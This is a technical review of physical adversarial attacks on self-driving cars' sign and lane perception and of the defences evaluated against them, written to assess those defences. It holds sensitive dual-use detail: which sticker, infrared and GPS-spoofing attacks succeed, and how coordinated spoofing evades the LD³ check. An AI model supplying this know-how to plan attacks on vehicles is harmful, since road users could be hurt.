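If the authorities lower a speed limit from 45 to 30 after the last photograph was taken, the defence can replace a correct reading with a wrong one. The classifier reads the new sign as 30, but the three old photographs all show 45, so 45 wins by three votes to one.

The vote count is the same as for the attacked stop sign, so the car cannot use it to tell an attack from a lawful change to the sign. Etim suggests issuing a warning when the current label differs from the past ones, and accepts that the cause may not be an attack.

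One new photograph would tie the vote at two each, and a second would give the new limit a majority. The photographs of each sign in the test were taken 8 to 33 months apart, so the error could easily last more than a year.

The car could instead obey whichever label calls for more caution. It would then respect both the new limit of 30 and the attacked stop sign. But it would also stop for any false stop sign, which makes appearing attacks easier.

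Temporary signs are even harder to check. A speed limit for two weeks of roadworks will usually be missing from the old photographs, so a majority vote would reject it. If the Street View car passes during those two weeks, the temporary limit could stay in the record for years. Neither a DiffSign poster nor a newly installed sign would appear in the old photographs, so a missing match doesn't distinguish the two.

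The car also has to fetch photographs of the right sign. Signs for different directions can stand a few metres apart at a crossroads, so a small position error could bring up the wrong one. Etim assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the GPS signal. The defence depends heavily on this assumption because all three votes from old photographs rely on the same position. An attacker who could shift that position to another sign might win the vote by three to one without touching the real sign.

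A car without a connection would need the photographs in advance. The automatic download service also often returned low-resolution images, and some signs required manual screenshots. If the car knows its route, it can classify the old photographs before it reaches the sign, so the vote adds almost no delay. But then it might as well store only the labels, which would amount to a map of signs. A map takes up less space, and whoever maintains it could enter a new speed limit on the day the limit takes effect.

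### Checking a sign's parts against each other

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes KEMLP, a system that uses further evidence from the same image. Stickers may change a classifier's answer without changing the sign's outline. KEMLP uses two kinds of rule to connect a main classifier to separate detectors of shape, colour and content.

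A permissive rule gives evidence that is enough to identify a sign, such as "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign." A preventive rule gives evidence that a sign must have, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, its border is an octagon." Separate networks check the two rules. Training keeps false positives low in the permissive network, so that its octagon detections are reliable, and keeps false negatives low in the preventive network.

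For each possible answer $o$, with 1 for "stop" and 0 for "not stop", KEMLP adds up the weights of everything that fits:

$$P(o) \propto \exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}\{o = s_*\} + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \Rightarrow o\} + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}\{o \Rightarrow s_j\}\Big).$$

Here $s_*$ is the main classifier's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the outputs of the permissive and preventive detectors, the $w$ terms are learned weights, and $b_o$ accounts for some answers being more common than others. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A rule "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

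Suppose the main classifier has a weight of 2, each rule has a weight of 2.5, and $b_o$ is zero. The table adds the contributions of the main classifier, the permissive rule and the preventive rule, in that order.

| Image | Main classifier | Octagon detected | Score for "stop" | Score for "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with stickers | Not stop | Yes | 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 2 + 0 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
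| Attacked speed limit sign | Stop | No | 2 + 2.5 + 0 = 4.5 | 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |

The rules correct the classifier in both cases. The permissive rule is decisive for the stop sign, and the preventive rule for the speed limit sign.

### When the combination beats the classifier

Gürel and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, KEMLP is more accurate than its main classifier, averaged over clean and attacked images. The proof assumes that the networks' errors are independent once the true sign is known, for both clean and attacked images.

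For a permissive detector, let $\alpha$ be how often it responds to real stop signs and $\varepsilon$ how often it responds to other signs. For a preventive detector, $\alpha$ is how often it rejects other signs and $\varepsilon$ how often it rejects real stop signs. If there are $n$ detectors of each kind and all have the same rates, the condition becomes

$$\frac{a - \tfrac{1}{2} + n(\alpha - \varepsilon)}{n+1} \;>\; \sqrt{\frac{4}{n+1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-A}} .$$

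$A$ is the main classifier's average accuracy, and $a$ is its accuracy on clean or on attacked images. The condition must hold for both.

Suppose the classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and half the images are attacked, so $A = 0.5$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, five detectors of each kind give 0.63 on the left side of the condition and 0.68 on the right for attacked images, so the guarantee does not apply. With six of each, the values are 0.66 and 0.63, and it does.

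The experiments had only one rule of each kind per sign. For the stop signs with stickers, even perfect detectors would not meet the theorem's condition, since the left side would be 0.28 and the right side 1.22. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP can still beat the classifier without meeting it. But the theorem does not explain the experimental results, which have to be judged without its support.

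### What KEMLP recovered

Gürel and colleagues tested 12 of the 43 German sign types. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a normally trained classifier without and with KEMLP.

| Test | Classifier alone | With KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| RP2 stickers on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |
| Bounded perturbation, 4/255 | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| Bounded perturbation, 8/255 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
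| Bounded perturbation, 32/255 | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial fog, stronger setting | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Adversarial stretching, stronger setting | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| Low contrast, no attacker | 57.6 | 72.4 |

The sticker result rests on only 40 images. The classifier alone got 2 right, and KEMLP got 35. The researchers added the stickers digitally, so the test did not cover changes in angle or light. Without KEMLP, a classifier retrained on signs with small adversarial rectangles got 36 right, but it scored only 28.8% under the 8/255 perturbation, worse than the normally trained classifier. KEMLP's main advantage is that it helped against every kind of attack in the table without retraining the classifier.

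These figures probably overstate somewhat how well KEMLP would work in a car. KEMLP has a setting for how often to expect the main classifier to be under attack, and the researchers reported results at the best value for each group of tests: 0.4 for stickers, 0.8 for bounded perturbations and 0.2 for effects such as low contrast. A car would have to use one value, chosen in advance. With the value fixed at 0.5, the researchers still report better results for KEMLP than for the classifiers alone.

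A more serious gap is that the white-box attacks targeted only the main classifier. The researchers did not attack the whole KEMLP system directly because it separates the sign's border from the rest of the sign with an older image-processing method that gradients cannot pass through. Instead, they trained a substitute to imitate the system and transferred attacks from the substitute. KEMLP scored 76.2% against these attacks at 8/255, but transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones.

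KEMLP's detectors do not depend on the main classifier's weights, but they read the same image, so an attacker who knew the rules could target the sign's border. The thin ring that Ji and colleagues placed around a sign's outline covers some of the pixels that KEMLP uses to check the shape. If a DiffSign image kept the octagon, the permissive rule would support the false sign.

The rules also take work to write. Six of the 12 signs had a unique border, and the other six needed detectors for digits, arrows or a blank centre. The system used 19 networks, and covering all 43 sign types would need many more rules.

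### Maps and lidar for lanes

A second safety system adds little protection if it relies on the same source as the first. When Sato and colleagues fed false lane positions into a Toyota Camry's steering software, the lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same lane detector. The forward collision warning did not depend on lane detection, but it sounded in only five of the ten crashes, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated.

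Lidar does not depend on the camera, and it can detect lane lines because paint and asphalt reflect its laser pulses slightly differently. It should not register a stripe of sunlight as paint, but it might well detect a false painted line as a lane marking. Comparison with a high-definition map should expose both false lines, since neither would be on the map.

Cost was the main objection to lidar. Sato and colleagues cite a 2018 price of at least $4,000 per unit, which is probably out of date, and note that ordinary cars with lane centring generally had no lidar. They consider maps more practical, despite the upkeep, but Tesla rejected detailed maps for Autopilot because it thought the approach was impossible to scale.

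Positioning error is harder to solve just by spending more money. If the car misjudges its heading by 1°, its estimate of where a mapped line lies 30 m ahead shifts sideways by 0.52 m (30 × tan 1°). On a local road, a car reaches the line after drifting only 0.285 m. A threshold tight enough to prevent that drift would raise false alarms whenever the heading was slightly off, while a looser one would let the attack through.

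### Using detected lanes to check the car's position

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurements of such a comparison, although it uses lane detection to check the car's position rather than the reverse. The defence is meant for driverless cars that steer by their position on a detailed map. These cars locate themselves by combining GPS, lidar and motion sensors, but an attacker who transmits false GPS signals can sometimes still shift the combined position sideways. The car then "corrects" an error that does not exist and drifts out of its lane.

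Their defence, LD³, calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from its map position and once from the detected lane lines. It then accumulates the difference:

$$S_i = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1} + |D_i^{map} - D_i^{lane}| - b\big).$$

The allowance $b$ absorbs ordinary errors, and LD³ raises an alarm when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The researchers set $b = 0.6$ m and $\tau = 0.1$ m. If the difference is 0.65 m in one frame and 0.70 m in the next, $S_i$ rises from 0 to 0.05 m and then to 0.15 m, which triggers the alarm. LD³ ignores stretches where the map shows no lane lines, such as crossroads. Only 15 of 1,813 GPS attack attempts reached their goal in such places.

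LD³ detected all 562 attacks on recorded drives and raised no false alarms, although Shen and colleagues chose $b$ and $\tau$ using the same recordings. On average, it detected the attack before the car was 0.5 m off centre. That distance is probably too optimistic, because they imitated the attack by shifting the map position one way and the lane measurement the other, which doubles the difference between them. In a real car, the difference would equal only the error in the map position, because steering changes both measurements together. LD³ also detected every attack in a driving simulator, where the car always stopped in its lane.

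The allowance of 0.6 m matters most for lane attacks. Shen and colleagues needed it because the two measurements differed by up to almost 0.6 m in normal driving, even though the map position was normally accurate to centimetres. If a lane-centring car used the same check, an attacker could shift the detected lane by just under 0.6 m without raising an alarm, and the car would settle that far off centre. It would still be inside a highway lane, where a car can be up to 0.735 m off centre before crossing the line, but it would be well over the line on a narrow local road.

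### Attacks on two sources at once

An alarm shows that two measurements differ, but not which one is wrong. LD³ responds by stopping the car in its lane. At the average highway speed in the tests, 27.3 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 93 m, and the car has to keep steering until it stops. To steer, LD³ combines both measurements and gives less weight to the one that has recently put the car further from the centre. If the recent distances from the centre add up to 4 m according to the map and 1 m according to lane detection, their geometric mean is 2 m, and LD³ assigns the two sources uncertainties of 4/2 = 2 and 1/2 = 0.5. In the full system, LD³ also includes each source's own estimate of its uncertainty.

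Shen and colleagues tested stopping the car in response to lane errors caused by the dirty road patch. The car strayed by an average of only 0.08 m while stopping. But the patch would still have made the car stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous on a busy highway.

The defence fails if both measurements are wrong in the same way. Suppose the car is 1 m to the right of the lane centre. False GPS signals put its map position at the centre, and a patch on the road makes the lane detector place it there too. The difference between the measurements is zero, so $S$ stays at zero and the defence raises no alarm. Combining the measurements would not help, since both give the same wrong position.

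Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it. They argue that such an attack would be very hard to coordinate because the GPS attack works only when the car's other sensors happen to be inaccurate. The attacker cannot predict where that will happen, and so cannot know where to put the patch.

That argument is good when applied to cars that combine several sensors to find their position. It is weaker for a cheaper car that relies mainly on GPS, because the attacker could choose the place in advance. It also does not cover an attacker with access to the car's computer. Jing and colleagues had already replaced camera images in a Tesla's memory, and someone with similar access might be able to change the position data as well.

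## Why attacks that fool a network often fail on commercial cars

Researchers usually test attacks on sign recognisers using networks that anyone can download. Production cars run proprietary software that may combine many frames before it acts. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested published attacks on four commercial car models, and most of the attacks failed. The study attributes part of this failure to a feature that works like a defence, although carmakers do not seem to have designed it as one.

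### Two successes in 30

The researchers tested sign-hiding attacks in 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. In 28 combinations, the attack had no effect. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs at 5 mph. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The inventors of one attack had already reported success on a commercial car, but that success did not carry over to other car models.

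Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one combination well. An attack that worked on 60% of drives would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But bad luck cannot explain failures in 28 of the 30 combinations. If every attack had worked on half of all drives, three runs of each would have produced at least one success in about 26 combinations.

However, the two averages may not measure quite the same thing. Papers on sign attacks often count successes image by image, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their photographs and video frames, but a car's response depends on everything its camera records as it approaches the sign.

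### How memory changes the odds

Spatial memorisation, as the study calls it, keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory after 60 seconds.

A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. (Lane attacks also have to last for many frames, but for a different reason: one wrong frame barely moves the car.)

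Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{hiding}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{appearing}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, the hiding attack succeeds on 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of approaches, while the appearing attack is practically certain to succeed because its chance of failure is 0.1²⁰. A hiding attack would need a 99.5% success rate at each moment to succeed on 90% of approaches, whereas an appearing attack with a 10% rate at each moment would succeed on 88%.

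The study's own measures, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, allow the success rate to change with distance. If $a_i$ is the rate at moment $i$, they amount to

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} a_i, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-a_i).$$

The number of moments, $m$, now depends on the distance over which the car can detect the sign, the car's speed and the time it needs to memorise a sign, rather than being chosen arbitrarily.

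Hiding attacks can succeed much more often at higher speeds because the car has fewer chances to detect the sign. Suppose a car can detect a sign over the last 45 m and needs one second to memorise it. At 5 mph, the car travels 2.2 m per second and has about 20 chances. At 45 mph, it has only two. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would succeed on 12% of approaches at 5 mph and 81% at 45 mph. Because the researchers drove at 5 mph, their results may understate how well hiding attacks would work in normal traffic.

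The researchers also prove that when the rates at each moment are the same, SysAA, the chance of succeeding at least once, is never lower than SysHA, the chance of succeeding every time. With five moments, the gap can reach 93.8 percentage points when every rate is 50%, which gives 3.1% for hiding and 96.9% for appearing.

Both measures still multiply the rates, so they assume that the moments are independent. But successive views of a sign are similar, so a patch that fails in one frame because of glare will probably fail in the next. If the moments were completely dependent, an attack would either work throughout the approach or not at all, and both kinds of attack would succeed with probability $p$. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes.

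### How much does memory explain?

Mathematically, memory makes a sign harder to hide, but the road tests do not show that memory caused the attacks to fail. The one car that did not remember a sign for 60 seconds resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the attacked stop signs was one of the three that did remember. Four cars are too few to prove that memory is useless, but something else must have protected at least one of them. One possibility is that the attacks transferred poorly from research networks to the cars' own software.

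The road tests also did not include appearing attacks, so the prediction that memory helps these attacks is based on mathematics. DiffSign's 97% success on two commercial cars fits the prediction but does not show how much memory contributed.

Memory is still an attractive defence against hiding attacks because it works with any sign recogniser and needs no change to the network. However, it stores false detections as well as correct ones. A carmaker could require more evidence before the car memorises a sign, but this would give a hiding attack more opportunities to keep a real sign out of memory.

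### Voting across frames

A majority vote is one way to require more evidence. The table compares memory, which stores a sign after one detection, with a vote over seven frames, in which at least four must agree. The frames are again assumed to be independent.

| Attack's success per frame | Hiding, with memory | Appearing, with memory | Either attack, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 91.8% | 12.6% |
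| 50% | 0.8% | 99.2% | 50% |
| 90% | 47.8% | almost 100% | 99.7% |

Voting across frames works well against attacks that succeed in a minority of frames, but it makes attacks that succeed in most frames more reliable, because it discards the few frames in which the network's output was correct.

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined voting with three other measures. Their system processes images from a mid-range and a long-range camera in four steps:

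1. Reduce each colour channel to 5 bits and apply a 3 by 3 median blur. This combination of filters is known as feature squeezing.
2. Run the recogniser and soften its confidence scores.
3. Keep the answer from whichever camera gives the less uncertain result.
4. Take a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to frames with high contrast, sharpness and confidence.

The second step divides the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $\tau$ of 3 before converting them to probabilities:

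$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} .$$

Suppose the raw scores for "stop", "yield" and "no entry" are 6, 3 and 0. The usual formula, with $\tau = 1$, gives probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Raising $\tau$ to 3 softens them to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, so softening cannot correct a wrong label by itself. Joshi and colleagues report that it shrinks an attacker's gradients by about 40%. That should not hinder PGD much, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient.

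The third step measures uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. Choosing the label with lower entropy makes sense if one camera has a blurred view. But if an attack produces a confident false label in one camera, the system could choose it over a correct but less confident label from the other.

### How the voting system was attacked

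Joshi and colleagues tested the system on 100 one-second sequences of signs and traffic lights. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 37.4 | 18.2 |
| PGD adapted to the defence | 42.1 | 26.4 |
| One perturbation designed for seven-frame windows | 39.8 | 23.7 |

Joshi and colleagues' conclusion gives 18.2% as the success rate of adaptive attacks, but their results show 23.7 to 26.4%. Even these figures may be too low. The adapted PGD averages gradients over the filters and the softened scores as if they were random, but both always give the same output for the same image. The real obstacle is that rounding colours gives no useful gradient, and the paper does not explain how the attack overcomes this. It also does not describe an attack on the choice between cameras.

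The meaning of the 18.2% figure is unclear. Joshi and colleagues trace all 548 remaining failures to causes such as bad weather, blocked views, small signs and the delay from voting, yet they give the same figure for standard PGD. Their measure also counts every missed or mislabelled object, including those the network would have got wrong without an attack.

Voting contributed only part of the improvement. Lengthening the window from three frames to seven lowered the failure rate from 21.4% to 18.2%, and extending it to one second lowered the rate only to 17.6%. Joshi and colleagues argue that short windows can handle a three-second disturbance because the system takes about 90 overlapping votes in that time. But a sticker stays on the sign the whole time, so if it fools the network in most frames, most of those votes will be wrong.

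They also photographed printed signs in 15 situations involving rain, glare, dirt and blocked views. The failure rate was 28.7%, close to the 31.2% in the matching digital tests. The experiment provides some evidence that the simulated weather and dirt were realistic, but none about printed adversarial patches.

### Real lighting weakens patches

Patches may also fail on the road because digital tests make them too clear. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP* (2023), built a benchmark of 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs to test this. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt a digital patch to match the sign's angle and how to adjust its brightness to match the scene:

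$$P_{relit} = \alpha P + \beta .$$

Here $P$ is the value of a patch pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, black patch pixels become 0.1 and white ones become 0.5, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast.

To choose this method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the real patches with digital ones. They then attacked three sign detectors, using the same patch for every sign of a given type. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first for a simple synthetic test and then, after the comma, for the realistic benchmark.

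| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 73.1, 39.2 | 88.6, 38.9 | 56.9, 28.0 |
| 10 by 20 inches | 88.3, 56.1 | 91.1, 52.8 | 72.6, 38.4 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6, 82.0 | 100.0, 86.1 | 96.4, 83.5 |

These results come from a version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 types by shape and size. In the main version, which has 100 types, the smallest patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points, and the two large patches raised it by 46 to 54 points.

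The synthetic test exaggerated the attack in every case. Lighting mattered more than angle. Leaving out the brightness adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. But the two large patches, which cover about as much of the sign as the RP2 stickers, still worked on more than 80% of signs, so realistic lighting weakens small patches much more than large ones.

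Memory would further reduce the success of hiding attacks. If the car had five independent chances to detect the sign, a 39.2% success rate per image would fall to 0.9% for the whole approach, and an 82% rate would fall to 37%. These figures are only a rough guide because the benchmark uses still photographs and counts wrong labels as well as missed signs.

An attacker who targets one particular sign may do better than these tests suggest. When Hingun and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, patches tailored to individual signs succeeded 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for patches shared by all signs of a type. Adversarial training was the only defence they tested, and it is not model-agnostic.

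### Distance matters too

In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches on a stop sign in front of a QCar, a small research vehicle whose onboard computer ran a YOLOv5 detector. They used an image generator to make patches that resembled natural pictures, starting from images of a peacock, a dog and a bear.

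At 0.30 m, the largest patches lowered the detector's average confidence in "stop" from 0.78 to between 0.42 and 0.46. At 0.90 m, the same patches lowered it from 0.90 by no more than 0.013. A patch that works only at close range would do little against a car with spatial memorisation, because the car would probably have memorised the sign before the patch took effect.

Much of the effect at close range may also have come from covering part of the sign. Plain black and white squares of the same size lowered confidence by 0.23 and 0.27 at 0.30 m, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for the adversarial patches. At 0.60 m, the large black square lowered confidence more than any of the adversarial patches. Attack studies that leave out this comparison can overstate how much the pattern itself contributes.

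D'Urso and colleagues kept the car and the sign still and did not test a defence. They measured confidence rather than braking, so the close-range results do not show that a moving car would have missed the sign.

### An infrared attack that lasts

An attacker can cover a whole sign with light instead of using a visible sticker. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), shone an infrared torch through a printed transparent film to project a pattern of squares onto a sign. People cannot see the pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter can detect it. The equipment cost less than $50.

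The design program needs only the recogniser's confidence scores. It starts with randomly placed squares, repeatedly replaces some of them, and keeps each change that brings the attack closer to its goal. It replaces fewer squares as the search continues. The program also allows for changes in angle, distance, brightness, alignment and motion blur, as in expectation over transformation.

The researchers mounted a camera behind a car's windscreen and drove towards the signs from 30 m away. The attack succeeded in 79.8 to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h, depending on its goal, and in 84.4 to 98.0% at 30 km/h. In one test, the recogniser gave the intended false label in 162 of 163 frames.

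A majority vote would accept a false label that appears consistently. Zimmer and colleagues argue that checks for sudden changes between frames would also have little effect, although they did not test any. Hiding the sign was less reliable. It worked in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h, so a car with spatial memorisation might still detect and store the real sign.

These tests used the researchers' own camera and publicly available networks, so they do not show that the attack would fool a car's built-in system. Bright light also weakens the attack. In digital tests on German signs, its success rate at getting speed-limit signs classified as the lowest limit fell from 96% at 10 lux to 5% at 5,000 lux. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter than 5,000 lux.

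### What stopped the infrared pattern

Existing defences gave only partial protection. In digital tests at 10 lux, the attack produced a wrong label 95.2% of the time without a defence. Median blur reduced this to 61.8%, non-local smoothing to 67.7% and adversarial training to 62.9%. Zimmer and colleagues did not test PatchCleanser, which they considered unsuitable partly because the pattern covers the whole sign.

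Their own model-agnostic defence uses Segment Anything to count the separate shapes in an image of a sign. The projected squares add edges and shapes, so the defence raises an alarm when the count is unusually high.

With a stationary camera, about 2% of attacked images and all 54 clean images passed the check. From the moving car, 25.3% of attacked images and 96.6% of clean ones passed. Distant signs were probably harder to divide into shapes because they filled fewer pixels.

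Even the moving-car result may be optimistic. The researchers chose the alarm threshold using the same images on which they reported the results. They also set it at 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving one, whereas a car would need a rule that worked at every distance.

An attacker could also use fewer squares. In digital tests, Zimmer and colleagues found that 16 squares were enough to hide 98% of signs from a YOLOv8 detector at 2,000 lux. They did not test whether their shape counter would catch a 16-square pattern, or one designed to keep the shape count low.

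## What the defences cost in clean accuracy, false alarms and time

The shape counter that Zimmer and colleagues built to defend against infrared patterns rejected 3.4% of clean images from the moving car. Drivers would face false alarms like these on every trip, although most will never meet an attacker. The table lists the drawbacks of the main defences beside their results.

| Defence | Place | What it needs | Attack tested | Adaptive? | Result | Clean cost | Time |
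|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image filters | Before | Nothing else | Dirty road patch | No | 99–100% of attacks still worked | None at those settings; at stronger ones the car left its lane | About 20 ms |
| Cautious planner | Inside and after | Network's internal layers, new planner | Dirty road patch | No | Drift cut by 55–91% | – | 20 network runs when confidence is low |
| Lane verifier | After | Line positions and image | Bounded; patches | Yes, in two stages | Missed 9.8% (bounded), 0.5–2.3% (patches) | Rejects 4–5% of real lines | 3 ms |
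| AD² | Before | Three cameras | Blur, ghost objects, interference | No | Caught all 2,670 | No false alarms in 1,780 | 0.16 ms |
| PatchCleanser with masked training | Around | Classifier trained on masked signs | Any patch inside a square of 2.4% of the image | Proof covers it | 60.0% certified | Accuracy 99.2% → 93.7% | 36–666 network runs |
| RLID | Before | Training on example patches | Patches on 5% of the image | Partly | Accuracy 30% → 87% | Up to 2 points | – |
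| DiffPIR | Before | Diffusion model | FGSM on stop signs | No | mAP50 73% → 98% | Distant cars seem 4–5 m closer | 1–2 s |
| Street View vote | Beside | Position, old photographs | Shadows on signs | No | 5 of 5 signs right | Can outvote a new speed limit | Almost none if done in advance |
| KEMLP | Beside | Rules and 19 networks | Stickers on stop signs | No | Accuracy 5% → 87.5% | Accuracy 99.4% → 98.3% | – |
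| LD³ | Beside | Detailed map | False GPS | No | Caught all 562 | No false alarms on the drives used for tuning | – |
| Seven-frame voting | Before and after | Two cameras | PGD | Partly | Attack success 42% → 26% | – | Up to seven frames |

(A dash marks a missing figure. The filter time comes from tests of similar filters by Chen and colleagues.)

The defences cannot be ranked by the results column because it mixes several kinds of measurement. PatchCleanser's 60.0% and RLID's 87% are both for German signs, but the 60.0% is a guaranteed minimum, while a better attack would probably lower the 87%. The attacks also differed in strength. Undefended ResNet-50s were 77% accurate against the patches used by Saxena and colleagues, and between 30 and 51% accurate against those used by Chen and Wei.

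The lane results are also hard to compare. A missed false line may or may not move the car, and only a driving simulation could convert the rate of missed lines into how far the car moves. The false-alarm rates are measured differently too. The verifier's rate is per line and AD²'s is per set of camera images, while LD³ adds up evidence over many frames. The times come from different computers and image sizes.

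### Several defences on one detector

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by testing several defences on the same small YOLO detector. They added patches digitally to photographs of stop signs and cars. In the table, times are multiples of the undefended detector's time, and the last three columns show attack success rates.

| Defence | Clean mAP50 | Time | RP2 on stop signs | SysAdv on stop signs | Patch on cars |
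|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 1 | 70.1% | 72.8% | 91.3% |
| JPEG compression | 53.7% | 6.7 | 68.2% | 75.1% | 89.5% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 47.2% | 1.1 | 49.0% | 52.1% | 64.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 55.8% | 5.6 | 70.1% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7% | 96.6 | 60.2% | 65.1% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 53.9% | 1 | 15.3% | 19.0% | 61.4% |
| AdROD | 54.1% | 13.1 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 24.7% |

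SysAdv is a patch attack that takes its range of sign sizes from real driving. Local gradient smoothing dampens areas where brightness changes sharply, and ObjectSeeker runs the detector many times with different parts of the image masked. The defences in the last two rows change the network itself.

No model-agnostic defence in the table was fast, accurate and effective at once. Local gradient smoothing was fast and stopped some attacks, but it lowered clean mAP50 by nine points. Segment and Complete barely affected clean images, but attacks on stop signs succeeded exactly as often with it as without it. It cut the success rate of square patches that hid people from 58.7% to 12.4%, so it seems to work mainly on patches like those it was trained to find.

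On a small Jetson AGX Xavier computer, the undefended detector takes about 15 milliseconds per image. If the same multiples hold there, JPEG compression would take 0.1 seconds and ObjectSeeker 1.4 seconds. The JPEG figure depends heavily on the machine, because the compression ran on the CPU rather than the GPU.

### Where the clean losses come from

Filters discard information whether or not it belongs to an attack. The best evidence on signs comes from *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, which tested five filters on GTSRB. With a ResNet-18 classifier, clean accuracy fell by 0.05 points with bit-depth reduction, 1.8 with JPEG compression, 4.8 with median blur and 22.0 with random resizing and padding. Histogram equalisation, which adjusts contrast, had almost no effect.

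The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the network. Random resizing lowered a vision transformer's clean accuracy by 3.0 points and the ResNet-18's by 22.0. The benefit under attack varied too. JPEG compression raised ResNet-18's accuracy on signs with RP2 stickers by 8.7 points but lowered that of Swin-T, another transformer, by 9.0.

Masks also remove information. For example, PatchCleanser's masks hid the digits of speed limit signs. Detectors do not change the image, but they sometimes flag genuine inputs because worn lane lines and distant signs can resemble attacks.

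### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Networks retrained to resist attacks lose clean accuracy too, even though nothing hides part of the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed that this loss can be unavoidable. Their example has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, with one reliable feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

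Each weak feature is random noise with a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct class. Take $p = 0.95$, $\eta = 0.03$ and 10,000 weak features. The sign of one weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift that average from +0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong under attack. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

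No classifier can do much better on both counts. After the attack, most examples of class +1 have a reliable feature of about +1 and weak features typical of class −1. Clean examples of class −1 look like this too in the 5% of cases where their reliable feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make errors on at most 1% of examples, so it must answer −1 for at least four fifths of that ambiguous 5%. It then gives the same answer, wrongly, for four fifths of the attacked examples that look the same. At most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, remain correct. In general, a clean error rate of $\delta$ limits accuracy under attack to

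$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

Accepting a clean error rate of 4% instead of 1% raises the limit from 19% to 76%.

### Does the conflict exist in real images?

The example works because its classes overlap. But Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no overlap between classes in four standard image datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, images from different classes were at least 0.21 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031.

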